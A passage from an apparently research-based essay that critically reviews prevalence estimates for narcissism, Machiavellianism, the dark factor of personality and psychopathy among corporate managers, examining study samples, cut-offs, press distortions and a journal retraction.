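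*The global epidemiology of personality disorder*, published in The Lancet Psychiatry in December 2025, is the newest global synthesis. Its prevalence analysis covers 139,373 people and excludes self-report questionnaires. The pooled rate of any personality disorder was 5.2% in high-income countries and 4.1% in poorer ones, again higher in men and lower in older people. The main results include no separate rate for NPD, but 6.2% for NPD alone looks high because it exceeds the pooled rate for all personality disorders together. The comparison is rough, because the interval for high-income countries, 3.7% to 7.3%, includes 6.2%, and Trull's 9.1% for any personality disorder is above that interval.

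None of this evidence is recent, despite the review's date. The review found no eligible surveys after 2014, according to The Mental Elf's *A global perspective on personality disorders*, and signs of publication bias suggest that its pooled rates may be somewhat too high. NESARC interviewed 36,309 people in a third wave in 2012 and 2013, but Gawda found no NPD figures from it.

### Narcissism as a trait, and whether it is rising

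All these rates are for the diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder. Narcissism as a personality trait has no prevalence, because the questionnaires have no agreed score at which a person counts as a narcissist. Researchers can compare groups' average scores, but any cut-off they choose determines the percentage of narcissists in advance, as with some of the psychopathy questionnaires.

Using the diagnosis to set the cut-off doesn't work well either. *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview* compared narcissism scales with interview diagnoses in 123 people, who had an average of 2.9 psychiatric diagnoses each. The 11 people with NPD scored higher on every scale, by 4.9 points on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. But the scales shared only 9% to 25% of their variance with the diagnosis, so any cut-off would miss some people with NPD and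 include many without it. These figures are also imprecise because there were only 11 cases.

The popular idea that narcissism is increasing rests mostly on trait scores. In 2008 the psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues reported that American college students' average score on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory had risen by about a third of a standard deviation since the early 1980s. Other psychologists found no rise in different student samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the rise Twenge reported would increase the share of people scoring more than two standard deviations above the old average from 2.3% to about 4.7%.

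Gawda concludes that the rate of NPD was stable from the 1980s to 2020, but the evidence is weak. Only 16 studies met the review's standards for comparison, some of them on prisoners, and Gawda says that the data allow no analysis of trends outside the United States. A change in the impairment rule moves the American rate from 6.2% to 1.0%, and differences that large could easily hide a real doubling over 30 years. The better evidence comes from American prisons, though it is a poor guide to people who have never been in prison. Among prisoners, the rate of NPD stayed level between 1980 and 2016 while the broader group of disorders to which it belongs became more common.

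### Which rule suits a question about power

Requiring suffering or impairment for a diagnosis makes sense when psychiatrists are deciding who needs help, but much less sense when deciding whom to trust with power. The requirement excludes grandiose people who have prospered. Someone who has lost three jobs through arrogance may get the diagnosis, but he is unlikely to be a candidate for anything important. Studies of narcissism in chief executives and presidents therefore rate the trait rather than use the diagnosis.

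The survey question also relies on respondents to report harm that other people are better placed to describe. Stinson and colleagues note that the harm from NPD falls largely on others. They cite Miller, Campbell and Pilkonis (2007), *Narcissistic personality disorder*, for the finding that NPD stood out among personality disorders for the pain it caused to people close to the narcissist. That study set out to test whether NPD meets the distress-or-impairment condition. A manager who humiliates his staff may sincerely report that his behaviour has never caused a problem.

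*DSM‐5‐TR Criteria and Domains for Narcissistic Personality Disorder* describes patients with high distress and significant problems in their relationships. But people mostly come to a clinic because something has gone wrong, so patients are a poor guide to narcissists in general. Power may also remove a narcissist's impairment without changing his personality. An employee who exploits his colleagues risks being fired, while the owner of the company can do the same for decades and have no problems to report.

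The case for keeping the rule is that, without it, ordinary self-confidence would count as a disorder. A gifted young violinist might think herself exceptional, dream of fame, crave applause, envy her rivals and seem arrogant to other students. She would then have five symptoms, even if she were kind to everyone she met. Under the looser NESARC rule, more than one in nine men in their twenties already qualify for the diagnosis, and dropping the condition altogether could only raise the rate. Screening candidates without the condition would turn away many harmless people.

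This is a good argument against counting symptoms alone, but requiring distress is a bad way to solve the problem. The violinist may be miserable about her envy, while a ruthless rival with the same ambitions may feel no distress at all. The rival differs from her in exploiting people and not caring about the effects, which are the sixth and seventh symptoms on the list. A count designed for choosing a template would require both of those symptoms and use other people's reports of the harm. Both NESARC rates can include people who have neither symptom. The share of grandiose people could also be higher than 6.2%, because both counts leave out those who say their grandiosity has never caused them any trouble.

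## Machiavellianism and the general dark factor

Machiavellianism is not a diagnosis. It has no list of symptoms like the one psychiatrists use, and argue over, when they count narcissists, and psychologists have not agreed on a score at which a person becomes a Machiavellian. There is therefore no rate to report for the public or any other group.

The oldest scale in common use, Christie and Geis's Mach-IV, has 20 statements, half of them worded so that a Machiavellian would disagree. Christie and Geis usually split their experimental groups at the median score and called the upper half "high Machs", which makes half of any group high by definition. Newer scales are shorter. The Dirty Dozen has four statements for each dark triad trait, and the Short Dark Triad, which Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published in 2014, has nine. On the Short Dark Triad's scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to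 5 (strongly agree), Machiavellianism answers usually average close to 3, the neutral midpoint, with a standard deviation of around 0.6, while psychopathy answers average nearer 2. Many of the Machiavellianism statements express a mild cynicism that plenty of decent people share.

If scores followed a bell curve with those figures, half of people would score above the midpoint, 20% above 3.5, 5% above 4 and 0.6% above 4.5. Any of these percentages could be used as the rate of Machiavellianism, because nothing about the trait makes one cutoff more correct than another.

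### Is it a separate trait?

In theory, Machiavellians are more patient than psychopaths. The Mach-IV questionnaire doesn't measure patience, which is one reason *What is malevolence?* gives Machiavellianism little attention. In some studies, Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores correlate above 0.80, which is higher than the correlation between different psychopathy questionnaires. Some psychologists suspect that the two are the same trait, which personality researchers call Machiavellianism and clinicians call psychopathy.

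Miller, Hyatt and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Psychopathy and Machiavellianism* using factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest number of underlying traits that can explain a pattern of answers. They gave dark triad questionnaires to 393 people online and compared a model with a separate factor for each trait to one that merged Machiavellianism with psychopathy and kept narcissism separate. Both models fitted the data equally well, so the third factor added nothing to the explanation, though this doesn't prove that Machiavellianism and psychopathy are identical.

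Older research points the other way. Skinner, in *Personality Correlates of Machiavellianism*, cites several studies that found no link between clinical psychopathy and Mach scores, including one in which psychopathic prisoners did not score high. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because clinical ratings and questionnaires share little variance even when both are supposed to measure psychopathy, and psychopaths who end up in prison may be poor strategists. The choice of Machiavellianism scale may also matter, since Kavish, Jones and colleagues (2019) found only moderate associations between the Mach-IV and its alternatives in a sample of 184 prisoners.

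Newer scales try to fix the Mach-IV's problems by splitting the trait into parts. Mahadevan and Jordan used one with separate scores for planfulness, antagonism and agency (drive and assertiveness). Another separates cynical views from manipulative tactics. A nurse who thinks most people are selfish but looks after them well would score high on views and low on tactics. On the Mach-IV, she might get the same total as a colleague who manipulates everyone on the ward. When choosing a mind to copy, the person to worry about is high in tactics and planfulness, and a Mach-IV total can't identify that person.

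### Sixteen statements and 37,000 people

If the dark traits are this hard to separate, it makes sense to measure what they share, the dark factor (D). Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, who proposed D, presented a questionnaire for it in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (2019). The questionnaire now has versions of 70, 35 and 16 items. Hilbig and co-authors (2022) concluded that D alone is enough to represent how people high in dark traits weigh their own gains against other people's.

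The largest public set of answers comes from the 16-item version, the D16. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered it, each in their own language where a translation existed. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2024), in *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences*, used the data to study voting and ideology, and found that people with higher scores leaned further to the right. *What is malevolence?* used the same data to show how many people gave dark answers to particular statements:

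| Statement, paraphrased | Dark answer | Ordinary | Strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would take a punch if someone I dislike got two | Agree | 13.4% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree | 10.3% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 8.2% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| I find it hard to see someone suffering | Disagree | 7.6% | 3.8% | 11.4% |

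A further 14.5% strongly agreed that it is wise to keep track of information that could be used against people later. That figure excludes people who agreed but not strongly, so the total who agreed must be higher. These percentages are not weighted to adjust each country's sample to its population.

The essay interprets the answer about hell as a sign that a "concerningly large minority" have sadistic preferences towards at least some people. Including preferences towards only "some people" makes this a broad definition of sadism. A woman whose brother was murdered might agree with the statement while thinking of one man, and have no wish to hurt anybody else. The researchers who built the scale classify the item under a facet of amoralism that includes resentment, not under sadism. Religious belief also affects how much the answer means, since an atheist gives up nothing by agreeing to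 go to hell. The reference to hell may sound like a figure of speech in some languages and a serious religious commitment in others.

The statement about keeping information is even more ambiguous, because an employee who saves a bullying manager's emails in case of a tribunal could agree with it in good conscience.

A large German household survey offers a rough check on the vengeful reading. In 2021, about 12% of its respondents chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale for the statement that they take revenge if they suffer a serious wrong. That is somewhat below the 16.7%, as one might expect when the statement is about what people do rather than what they would like to do. It suggests that a sizeable minority is vengeful. Vengefulness is a more ordinary failing than enjoying pain for its own sake, but it might be more serious in someone with the power to act on every grudge.

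### Careless, joking and dishonest answers

Some people click through a survey without reading it. Mahadevan and Jordan recruited 302 paid participants online and excluded 21 of them, or 7%. Ten gave the same answer to every statement on a page that mixed positively and negatively worded ones, six took part more than once, and five finished in less than a third of the usual time. None of the 302 admitted that their answers were untrustworthy, so researchers have to check for careless answers rather than rely on participants to report them.

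Respondents who click at random make a group look worse than it is. Two of the five possible answers count as agreement, so 40% of random clickers will agree that they would like to make people suffer. If 7% of the D16 respondents had clicked at random, they would account for 2.8 percentage points of the 16.7% agreement rate, and the rate among everybody else would be 14.9%. Random clicking could explain the whole result only if 42% of respondents had done it.

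Jokers distort the results more than careless people do because they all choose the shocking answer. *What is malevolence?* allows for about 4% of insincere respondents. Removing 4% of jokers as well as 7% of careless people lowers the rate to 11%. Jokers distort rarer answers much more. Only 3.7% of people strongly disagreed that most people deserve respect, so 4% of jokers could account for all of them.

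Dishonesty probably shifts the figure in the other direction, since more people have a reason to hide a cruel wish than to invent one. If a quarter of those who have the wish deny it, a reported 11% would mean a true rate of about 15%, close to the figure the calculation started from. The quarter is only an illustration, because no one can tell from an anonymous survey how many people lied.

Other people's ratings can partly check self-reports. *What is malevolence?* reports a study of 259 heterosexual couples who had been together for six years on average. The women tended to rate their partners as less psychopathic than the men rated themselves, and they were least accurate about manipulation (the two ratings correlated at only 0.32). The men reported traits that their partners had not noticed or would not mention. This is evidence against the idea that people mostly hide these traits when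 they answer anonymously, although it can't show what the men left out.

Self-deception is harder to get around. In a test for overclaiming, people say how familiar they are with a list of names and ideas, some of which don't exist. People high in narcissism claim to recognise more of the invented ones, even when there is no one to impress. Such a person may sincerely answer that he finds it hard to see others suffer, even if he doesn't.

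Using the whole scale removes much of the noise. Although 40% of random clickers agree with any given dark statement, only about 0.3% of them would average 4 or more across all 16, because their high and low answers average out. Single items also overstate how many people are dark overall. If 15% of people gave a dark answer to each of 16 unrelated statements, 93% would give at least one. The D16 statements are related, so the real share must be lower, but a person who wants revenge may still give no dark answers to the other 15.

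### The website scores

The researchers also run a public website where more than two million people have taken the D16 or the 70-item version and seen how they compare with others. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3% of them average at least 4 out of 5. Someone would score a 4, for example, by agreeing with every dark statement and disagreeing with every kind one. The essay describes such answers as concerning in anyone with significant influence over very powerful AI.

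This cut-off is based on people's answers, so it does not fix the percentage in advance. The 3% is far below the 16.7% who agreed with the statement about suffering, as it should be. But the website's visitors were not a random sample. They were curious enough about dark personality to take a test, and may have been worried about themselves, proud of themselves or following a friend's link. One research sample from the site was 48% female, with an average age of 30 and participants from over 100 countries, which makes it more varied than the usual sample of psychology students, but still young.

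The estimated share of the public scoring above 4 depends heavily on who visits the site. If scores follow a bell curve, that share would be 0.9% if visitors are on average half a standard deviation darker than the public, and 8.4% if they are half a standard deviation kinder. People who answer as a joke can also inflate the estimate, because picking the worst answer to everything gives a score well above 4. The site asks people at the end whether they want their answers deleted, which should remove some of them. A few per cent is a reasonable guess for the share of people with very dark views of this kind, but the data don't support a more exact figure.

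### Countries and American states

The website answers also supplied the largest comparison of places. In *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and a separate sample of 144,576 people in the 50 American states. They built an index from 2000 to 2004 figures on corruption, inequality, poverty and homicide, about 20 years before people answered the questionnaire. Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, reports that people in countries and states that did worse on the index tended to have higher D scores. The link was stronger among younger people and in more individualistic societies.

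Denmark, Finland and Sweden had low scores and good conditions. Among US states, Nevada, New York, South Dakota and Texas scored highest and Vermont, Utah, Maine and Oregon scored lowest, according to BBC Science Focus's *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*. There were plenty of exceptions. Singapore scored high despite good conditions, Zambia scored low despite bad ones, and Louisiana and Mississippi scored lower than their conditions predicted.

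The effect is small. Zettler described it to BBC Science Focus as a small but statistically significant correlation, though the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* calls it moderate. By the usual convention in psychology, a small correlation is about 0.1 and a moderate one about 0.3, which correspond to 1% and 9% of the variation. Statistical significance is little evidence of size here. The comparison of countries is also less precise than the huge number of respondents suggests, because it covers only 183 countries, and neighbours such as the Scandinavian ones are hardly independent of each other. PsyPost's *Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries* describes similar regional clustering in other data.

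The democracy study found a similar pattern with a different questionnaire, the Dirty Dozen. Craig Neumann, Scott Barry Kaufman and Leanne ten Brinke compared the answers of 247,981 people in 75 countries. Dolan (2025), in *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows*, reports that dark scores fell, and scores for kindness and trust rose, at each step from autocracy to full democracy. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for age, education and income, and when they left out countries with very large samples, such as the United States and Brazil. But *Citizens in democratic countries have more benevolent traits, fewer malevolent traits* reports that the data came from Kaufman's website, where he offers a test of benevolent traits. People who seek out such a test in Norway may differ from those who do so in an autocracy, and adjusting for income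 wouldn't remove that difference.

Differences in how people use rating scales could also produce some of the national differences. Average D scores are below the midpoint of 3 in every country, so the "darkest" countries are those closest to 3. If two countries both have a true average of 2, but 5% of respondents in one and 20% in the other click at random, their averages will be 2.05 and 2.20 despite no difference in personality. Respondents in East Asia also tend to stay near the middle of rating scales, and China, Japan and South Korea all had high D scores and middling social conditions.

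*Country-level correlates of the Dark Triad traits in 49 countries* found a different pattern in another dataset, which covered 11,723 people, two thirds of them women, with an average age of 21.5. BBC Science Focus reports that only narcissism correlated with corruption and gender inequality in that study. Psychopathy was unrelated to such measures, and Machiavellianism was higher in countries where men and women were more equal. China was the only Asian country in the top four for any of the three traits. Both datasets are a weak basis for ranking countries, because this one sampled mostly young women and the other sampled people who like personality tests.

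Zettler and colleagues think that harsh conditions teach people to put themselves first. The 20-year gap only partly rules out the reverse explanation, that selfish people make a society corrupt. A country that was corrupt in 2002 had usually been corrupt in 1982 as well, and a selfish population could have helped to make it so. The democracy study has no time gap. Neither study can rule out a third cause, such as a war or an economic collapse that damaged both institutions and trust. Zettler and colleagues also don't know how long people had lived in the place where they took the test.

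An experiment by the economist Jonathan Schulz and his colleagues, described in BBC Science Focus, gives better evidence that the differences reach beyond questionnaires. People in several countries rolled a die in private and won money for reporting certain numbers. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest groups would report winning numbers only as often as chance predicts. Dishonesty was more common in countries with more corruption and rule-breaking. Schulz also found that Moroccans were about as likely as Americans to want to cooperate, but cooperated less because they were less likely to expect fairness in return. In one of the dark factor statements, the respondent asks why he should care about other people when no one cares about him. Someone could agree with that because he is callous, or because the people around him really don't care about him. In the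 second case, moving to a kinder place might change his answer.

*Psychopathy by U.S. state* estimated each state's average level of psychopathy from ordinary personality scores. It treats a state's share of psychopaths as a separate question, though some newspapers turned its ranking into a list of where psychopaths are most likely to live. Most of the variation is between people in the same place. Across 18 cultures on four continents, culture accounted for between 6% and 16% of the differences in dark triad scores, leaving at least 84% to individual differences and measurement error. Choosing a template from Denmark instead of Nevada would therefore offer very little protection.

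## Psychopathy among corporate managers

Occupation may be a better guide to psychopathy than country, and business leaders have a worse reputation than most. Babiak and colleagues, who include Robert Hare, recall that Hare said, in answer to a question at a 2002 talk to the Canadian Police Association, that not all psychopaths are in prison and some are in the boardroom. The questioner was a journalist, and the international press reported Hare's remark within days. Almost nobody had data on psychopathy in business at the time. Since then, news stories have put the share of psychopaths among business leaders at 3%, 4%, 12% and 21%. These figures come from different groups of people who took different tests.

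### Eight people in seven companies

The 3% and the 4% both come from the only study to have used Hare's full checklist on managers. It covered 203 people whom seven companies in the United States had chosen for management development programmes. The companies had between 150 and more than 40,000 employees, and all were clients of Paul Babiak, a consultant on leadership and staff conflicts. Most of the 203 already managed others: 21 were chief executives, presidents or division presidents, 51 were vice-presidents, 41 were directors and 42 were supervisors or managers. Another 45 managed nobody, but their companies thought they might one day. About 78% were men, and the average age was 46.

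Babiak scored all 203 managers on the PCL-R himself. He had interviewed each of them, watched them in meetings, talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and read personnel files with references and background checks. He had known some of them for up to two years. Few researchers outside prisons have had this much information about their subjects. His agreement with the companies also barred him from telling anyone there exactly what he was studying, so the managers did not know to prepare for a psychopathy assessment.

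The average score was 3.6 out of 40, and 80% of scores were between 0 and 3. But nine people scored 25 or more, and eight of them scored 30 or more, the usual cut-off. The highest score was 34. Eight out of 203 is 3.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 8%. Those eight people received about a third of all the points Babiak gave the group.

That interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and this sample was not random. The companies had hired a consultant who helped with poor morale and personal conflicts, and they knew he was interested in problem employees. Companies with difficult managers may be more likely to hire such a consultant. If most of the eight worked for one or two of the companies, the uncertainty is even larger.

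A bigger worry is that nobody else scored the same people independently, although Babiak discussed some of the scores with Hare and consulted another psychologist trained in the checklist. Two features of the results suggest that his overall opinion of a person may have influenced his scores on individual items. First, the items correlated strongly with one another, at 0.59 on average. A real syndrome could produce this, but so could a rater who has decided that someone is a psychopath and therefore scores doubtful items high. Second, if psychopathy is a continuum, the number of people should fall as scores rise at the high end, but only one person scored between 25 and 29, while eight scored between 30 and 34.

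The number of people who reached 30 also depends on a scoring adjustment. Babiak left out two items, on breaking the terms of a release from prison and on committing many kinds of crime, because they did not apply to executives. He then multiplied the total from the other 18 items by 20/18, as the checklist's manual prescribes, so 27 points out of a possible 36 became a score of 30. If he had given everyone zero on the two items instead, five of the eight would have scored between 27 and 29, and only three people, or 1.5% of the sample, would have reached 30.

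The manual's procedure is defensible, since an executive with no criminal record has had no chance to violate parole. But it assumes that he would have scored as high on the missing items as on the rest. Two reasonable ways of handling two missing items give headline figures that differ by more than a factor of two.

### The comparison with the public

A rate of 3.9% means little without a rate for other people on the same test, and nobody has given the full PCL-R to a large sample of the public. Babiak and colleagues therefore converted their scores to the scale of the short version, the PCL:SV, by multiplying them by 24/40. They compared the results with the MacArthur community sample of 514 adults:

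| | Corporate sample | Community sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 24) | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Standard deviation | 4.40 | 3.50 |
| 13 or more | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 18 or more | 3.0% | 0.2% |

These managers had fewer psychopathic features on average than the public. Most had fewer than ordinary people, but a small minority had a great many. Comparing only the averages would hide that minority.

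The table's figure of 3%, or six people, for scores of 18 or more on the short checklist doesn't fit the rest of the paper. A score of 30 on the full checklist converts to exactly 18 on the short one, so the eight people who scored 30 or more should all have reached 18, which would be 3.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

At the lower cut-off, the corporate rate was five times the community rate. Only 12 managers and six members of the public reached that cut-off, so the true ratio could plausibly be from about 2 to 13. At the higher cut-off, the ratio is 15 or more, but the community rate of 0.2% represents one person, so one case more or fewer would change the ratio greatly.

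The two groups also differed in sex and age, but neither difference explains the gap. Only 38% of the community sample were men. Even if all its high scorers had been men, a community group with the same proportion of men as the corporate sample would have had about 2.4% scoring 13 or more, less than half the corporate rate. The community sample was also younger, at 31 on average, which should have raised its rate if anything. Apart from a real difference, the remaining explanation is that the two groups had different raters, one of whom specialised in corporate psychopaths and had months to look for signs of them.

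Popular accounts often mix up which cut-off goes with which rate. The common claim of 3% among managers against 1% in the population rests on a single study, according to Fradera's (2013) *Workplace psychopathy*, a British Psychological Society digest of a review by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld. The 3% is probably the converted figure from Babiak's sample, for which the matching public figure is 0.2%. The 1% is Hare's guess. The claim therefore understates the gap the study found, though it may well be closer to the truth.

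### Rank, charm and performance

PCL-R scores were almost unrelated to rank (the correlation was 0.02), though they should have risen with it if psychopathic traits helped people to the top. High scorers were also no more likely to be on their company's list of high-potential employees. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, the paper lists two of the 51 vice-presidents, two of the 41 directors, two of the 42 managers and supervisors, and one person in another management post. That is about 4% to 5% at each of the three main levels.

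It is also only seven people. The missing two may have been among the 45 who managed nobody. If so, none of the 21 chief executives and presidents scored 25 or more, but finding none among 21 people would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 13%, so it would not show that such scores are rare at the top. Babiak and colleagues report that some high scorers already held senior jobs, as did most of the people in the study. Fradera's digest mistakenly states that high scorers tended to have higher positions, and others may have picked up this mistake.

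A lack of correlation in this sample doesn't show that there is none in companies generally, because employers had already picked out everyone in the sample as worth investing in. If psychopathic charm mainly helps people get noticed, comparing only those who were noticed would miss its effect.

Their colleagues' opinions support that possibility. For 140 of the participants, between five and ten colleagues had anonymously rated their skills. Higher psychopathy scores went with better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27), but worse ratings for management style (−0.49) and especially for being a team player (−0.71). Appraisals, mostly by the person's immediate boss, were also worse (−0.41). Ratings for leadership skills were unrelated to psychopathy, perhaps because that category covered both decisiveness and integrity.

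The −0.71 is a very large correlation for personality research, and some of it may reflect overlap between the sources of the two measures. The paper describes the checklist scores as independent of the company's ratings, which Babiak collected separately. But he had based the scores partly on conversations with each person's boss, colleagues and subordinates, who were also the people most likely to have filled in the company's rating forms. If a manager's team complained about him to Babiak and also gave him low ratings, the two measures would agree even if the team was being unfair. This problem doesn't affect the positive correlations in the same way, since a hostile team probably wouldn't have praised his communication.

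During the study, the companies dismissed two participants for poor performance, neither of whom had scored high on the checklist. They put two high scorers on probation, one for conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both kept their jobs, at least for the time being, and both began legal action against their employers. Babiak and colleagues think that high scorers talk their way past bad reviews. Four cases are too few to establish this, but the explanation is consistent with the finding that some companies saw leadership potential in people with bad appraisals.

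### "One in five CEOs"

A much larger figure appeared in The Independent in September 2016. In *One in five CEOs are psychopaths, new study finds*, Agerholm (2016) reported that about one in five corporate bosses were psychopaths, similar to the proportion among prisoners. The study sampled 261 people who worked in supply-chain management (buying goods and negotiating with suppliers), not CEOs.

Some news reports presented a finding about supply-chain professionals as one about CEOs. The coverage was based on the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, a press release for a psychology congress in Melbourne. The release described the sample as 261 corporate professionals in the supply-chain industry, but its first sentence was about the "upper echelons" of business. The Independent called the professionals bosses in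 its opening line and CEOs in its headline, and it mentioned the supply chain only in a quotation further down. ZME Science also wrote that as many as one in five CEOs might be psychopathic. The trade press gave the supply chain more prominence, as in Procurious' *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?*

Accounts differ on where the 261 people lived. Procurious describes a global survey, and ZME Science places them in the United States. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* reports that they were members of an Australian organisation, that 62% were men and that the group's average age was 48.

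The fullest description of the result is in *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations* (2017), the doctoral thesis of Nathan Brooks, a forensic psychologist and one of the researchers. He had published the study as a book chapter in 2016 with Katarina Fritzon, Simon Croom and Claire Bailey. The 261 people filled in the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R), the questionnaire that Lilienfeld developed, and 55 of them (21%) had a T-score of 65 or more.

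A T-score compares a person with the group that the test's publishers used to set its norms, whose average is 50 and standard deviation 10. A cut-off of 65 is therefore one and a half standard deviations above average, and 6.7% of people score above it if scores follow a bell curve. By this standard, about one in 15 ordinary people has "clinically significant" psychopathic traits. The supply-chain rate of 21% was about three times as high. The press release compared it with a figure of one in 100 for the general community, which would wrongly lead readers to conclude that it was 21 times as high.

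With a stricter cut-off, the same answers could have produced a much lower rate. If the scores followed a bell curve with the usual spread, a rate of 21% means that these professionals scored on average about 0.7 standard deviations above the norm group, which is a substantial difference. If the researchers had set the cut-off so that 1% of the norm group scored above it, in line with the press release's figure for the public, about 5% of the supply-chain professionals would have done so. That rate is close to Babiak's result and would have attracted less attention.

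The comparison with prisons has the same flaw. The figure of one in five for prisoners comes from trained raters who used the PCL-R, which draws on files and interviews, whereas the supply-chain professionals rated themselves on a questionnaire. Scores on the two kinds of test are only weakly related. Brooks also compares the professionals with offenders on the same questionnaire, the PPI-R. Surprisingly, the professionals' average was higher than that of the offenders in the test's own norms. Either supply-chain professionals are more psychopathic than convicted criminals, or the total score reflects something besides psychopathy.

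Boldness is the likely explanation. A large part of the PPI-R measures fearless dominance, which includes social confidence, calm under pressure and a taste for risk. Someone who negotiates contracts worth $50 million, the most common budget in the sample, probably needs all three. Brooks's thesis supports this reading. He gave the PPI-R to three other groups: 60 business people and business students, 115 members of the public and 44 offenders on probation or parole. The business group scored higher than the public on fearless dominance, while the offenders scored higher than the public on self-centred impulsivity, which covers selfishness, recklessness and blaming others. A high total can therefore reflect quite different traits in a business person and an offender, so it would be a poor way to choose which of them to copy and give power.

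Brooks is more cautious in the thesis than the coverage was. He calls the rate extremely high and writes that no one has replicated it and that it currently has no clear explanation. According to Agerholm, he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the team had looked at about 1,000 people and that the supply-chain study was the most interesting. The press release gave a range of 3% to 21% for the corporate world, and the headlines used the top of that range. Lilienfeld, who spoke at the same congress, described the research on psychopathy in particular occupations as preliminary.

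The press release also advertised a questionnaire that the team had developed to help companies screen job applicants. Babiak and Hare were developing their own at the time of the 2010 study, and they recommended such instruments in their paper. Both of the main estimates therefore come from people with a product to offer worried employers, though this doesn't make either figure wrong.

### What the journal retracted

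The data on the 261 people were in a book chapter, which the journal's retraction notice doesn't cover. The retracted paper was a separate review, *Psychopathic personality characteristics amongst high functioning populations*, which Brooks and Fritzon published in Crime Psychology Review on 21 September 2016, a week after the headlines. It repeated the claim that as many as one in five executives had the hallmarks of a psychopath. Some later accounts dismiss the 21% because they mistake the review's retraction for a retraction of the study itself.

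The problem with the review was its wording. According to Retraction Watch, a doctoral student at another university recognised sentences that resembled a passage in her dissertation, and the university complained in October 2016. Fritzon had been an external examiner for that dissertation in March, when she was also reading a draft of Brooks's thesis. She said two pages from the documents had got mixed up, and she had paraphrased the other student's account of an existing theory, thinking Brooks had written it. She apologised to the student and said Brooks had done nothing wrong.

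Bond University, where both of them worked, investigated and recommended a retraction. In its June 2017 notice, the journal said only that the authors and their institution had requested it. Nobody quoted by Retraction Watch alleged that the data were false or the percentage miscalculated. The good reasons to doubt the 21% figure are the choice of questionnaire, the low cut-off and the unusual sample, none of which depend on the review's retraction.

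### How the 21% became 12.9%

The meta-analysis *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* gives a similar figure, with a pooled rate of 12.9% for people in organisations, compared with 1.9% in community samples. Anyone who cites the 12.9% as the rate among managers is relying on three studies with 668 people in total. Two of them are Babiak's and the supply-chain study. The third, *Relationship between the extent of psychopathic features among corporate managers* (Spencer and Byrne, 2016), tested the staff of an Australian advertising agency.

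| Study | People | Test and cut-off | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babiak and colleagues | 203 people picked for management development | PCL-R, 30 or more, scored by a consultant | 3.9% |
| Supply-chain study | 261 supply-chain professionals | PPI-R, 65 or more, self-report | 21% |
| Spencer and Byrne | 204 agency staff | Levenson scale, above 70, self-report | about 11–15% |

The last rate is estimated from the pooled figure and the other two studies. It is surprisingly high, because only 2.3% of a norm group should exceed a T-score of 70, which is two standard deviations above average.

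Most of the agency's staff were not leaders. Senior managers made up 9.8% of them, or 20 people, and 48% were low-level employees. The pooled figure therefore combines an expert's ratings with results from two questionnaires, and executives with junior advertising staff. Its confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%, which includes all three of the rates that went into it. The Madrid reviewers advise some caution because there are few studies. A better reason is that the 12.9%, like the review's overall 4.5%, depends on which studies happened to be included. There is still only one study of managers assessed with Hare's checklist, and it identified eight people as psychopathic.

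Spencer and Byrne found that high levels of primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative part of the trait, occurred mostly among the agency's senior managers. This differs from Babiak's result, and the agency is in one way a better place to study rank because its staff ranged from juniors to the people in charge. But the finding depends on about 20 senior managers at one firm in an industry that rewards self-promotion. Spencer and Byrne had also expected these managers to lower their subordinates' job satisfaction, but the evidence for that was unclear.

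### The 12% of senior leaders

The most recent of the popular figures comes from a June 2021 Fortune magazine article, *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths* (Croom, 2021). Croom, a professor of supply-chain management and one of the researchers behind the 21% figure, wrote that he and his colleagues had found a range of psychopathic traits in 12% of senior corporate leaders. He concluded that psychopathy was up to 12 times as common among senior managers as in the general population. The article names no study, sample, test or cut-off, and its headline calls the 12% psychopaths, although Croom reported only that they had a range of psychopathic traits.

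The likely source is *Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021), which came out that October. It studied two samples of executives, one made up entirely of people in procurement. Its abstract reports more psychopathic traits than the few earlier studies of corporate psychopathy found, slightly higher levels in men than in women, and a significant link with seniority, but it doesn't mention 12%.

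The procurement sample in the 2021 paper may include the 261 professionals from the earlier study. Brooks's 2016 thesis listed a paper by the same three people, on psychopathy in "supply executives", as forthcoming in the same journal, and the University of San Diego's record of the 2021 paper mentions an amended version with a different title. If the samples overlap, the 12% and the 21% are not independent findings, because many of the same people would be counted in both. The link with seniority would also be subject to the same doubt about boldness, since confident people tend to be promoted.

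Croom's "12 times" comes from dividing 12%, his rate for senior leaders, by the traditional 1%. If his rate also came from a questionnaire, it is fairer to compare it with the rates for other groups who filled one in. The pooled rate for university students, nearly all of it from questionnaires, was 8.1%. On that comparison, senior leaders are about one and a half times as likely as students to be psychopaths.

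News sites have since presented these numbers as updates of each other, although the later researchers used a different test and cut-off and studied different people. Moguldom describes a column by the business psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, who cited the 2010 finding that psychopaths were at least three times as common among executives as in the population, and then a figure of 20% from more recent data. A reader would naturally think that better research had raised the estimate.

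### Broadmoor patients and Dutton's list

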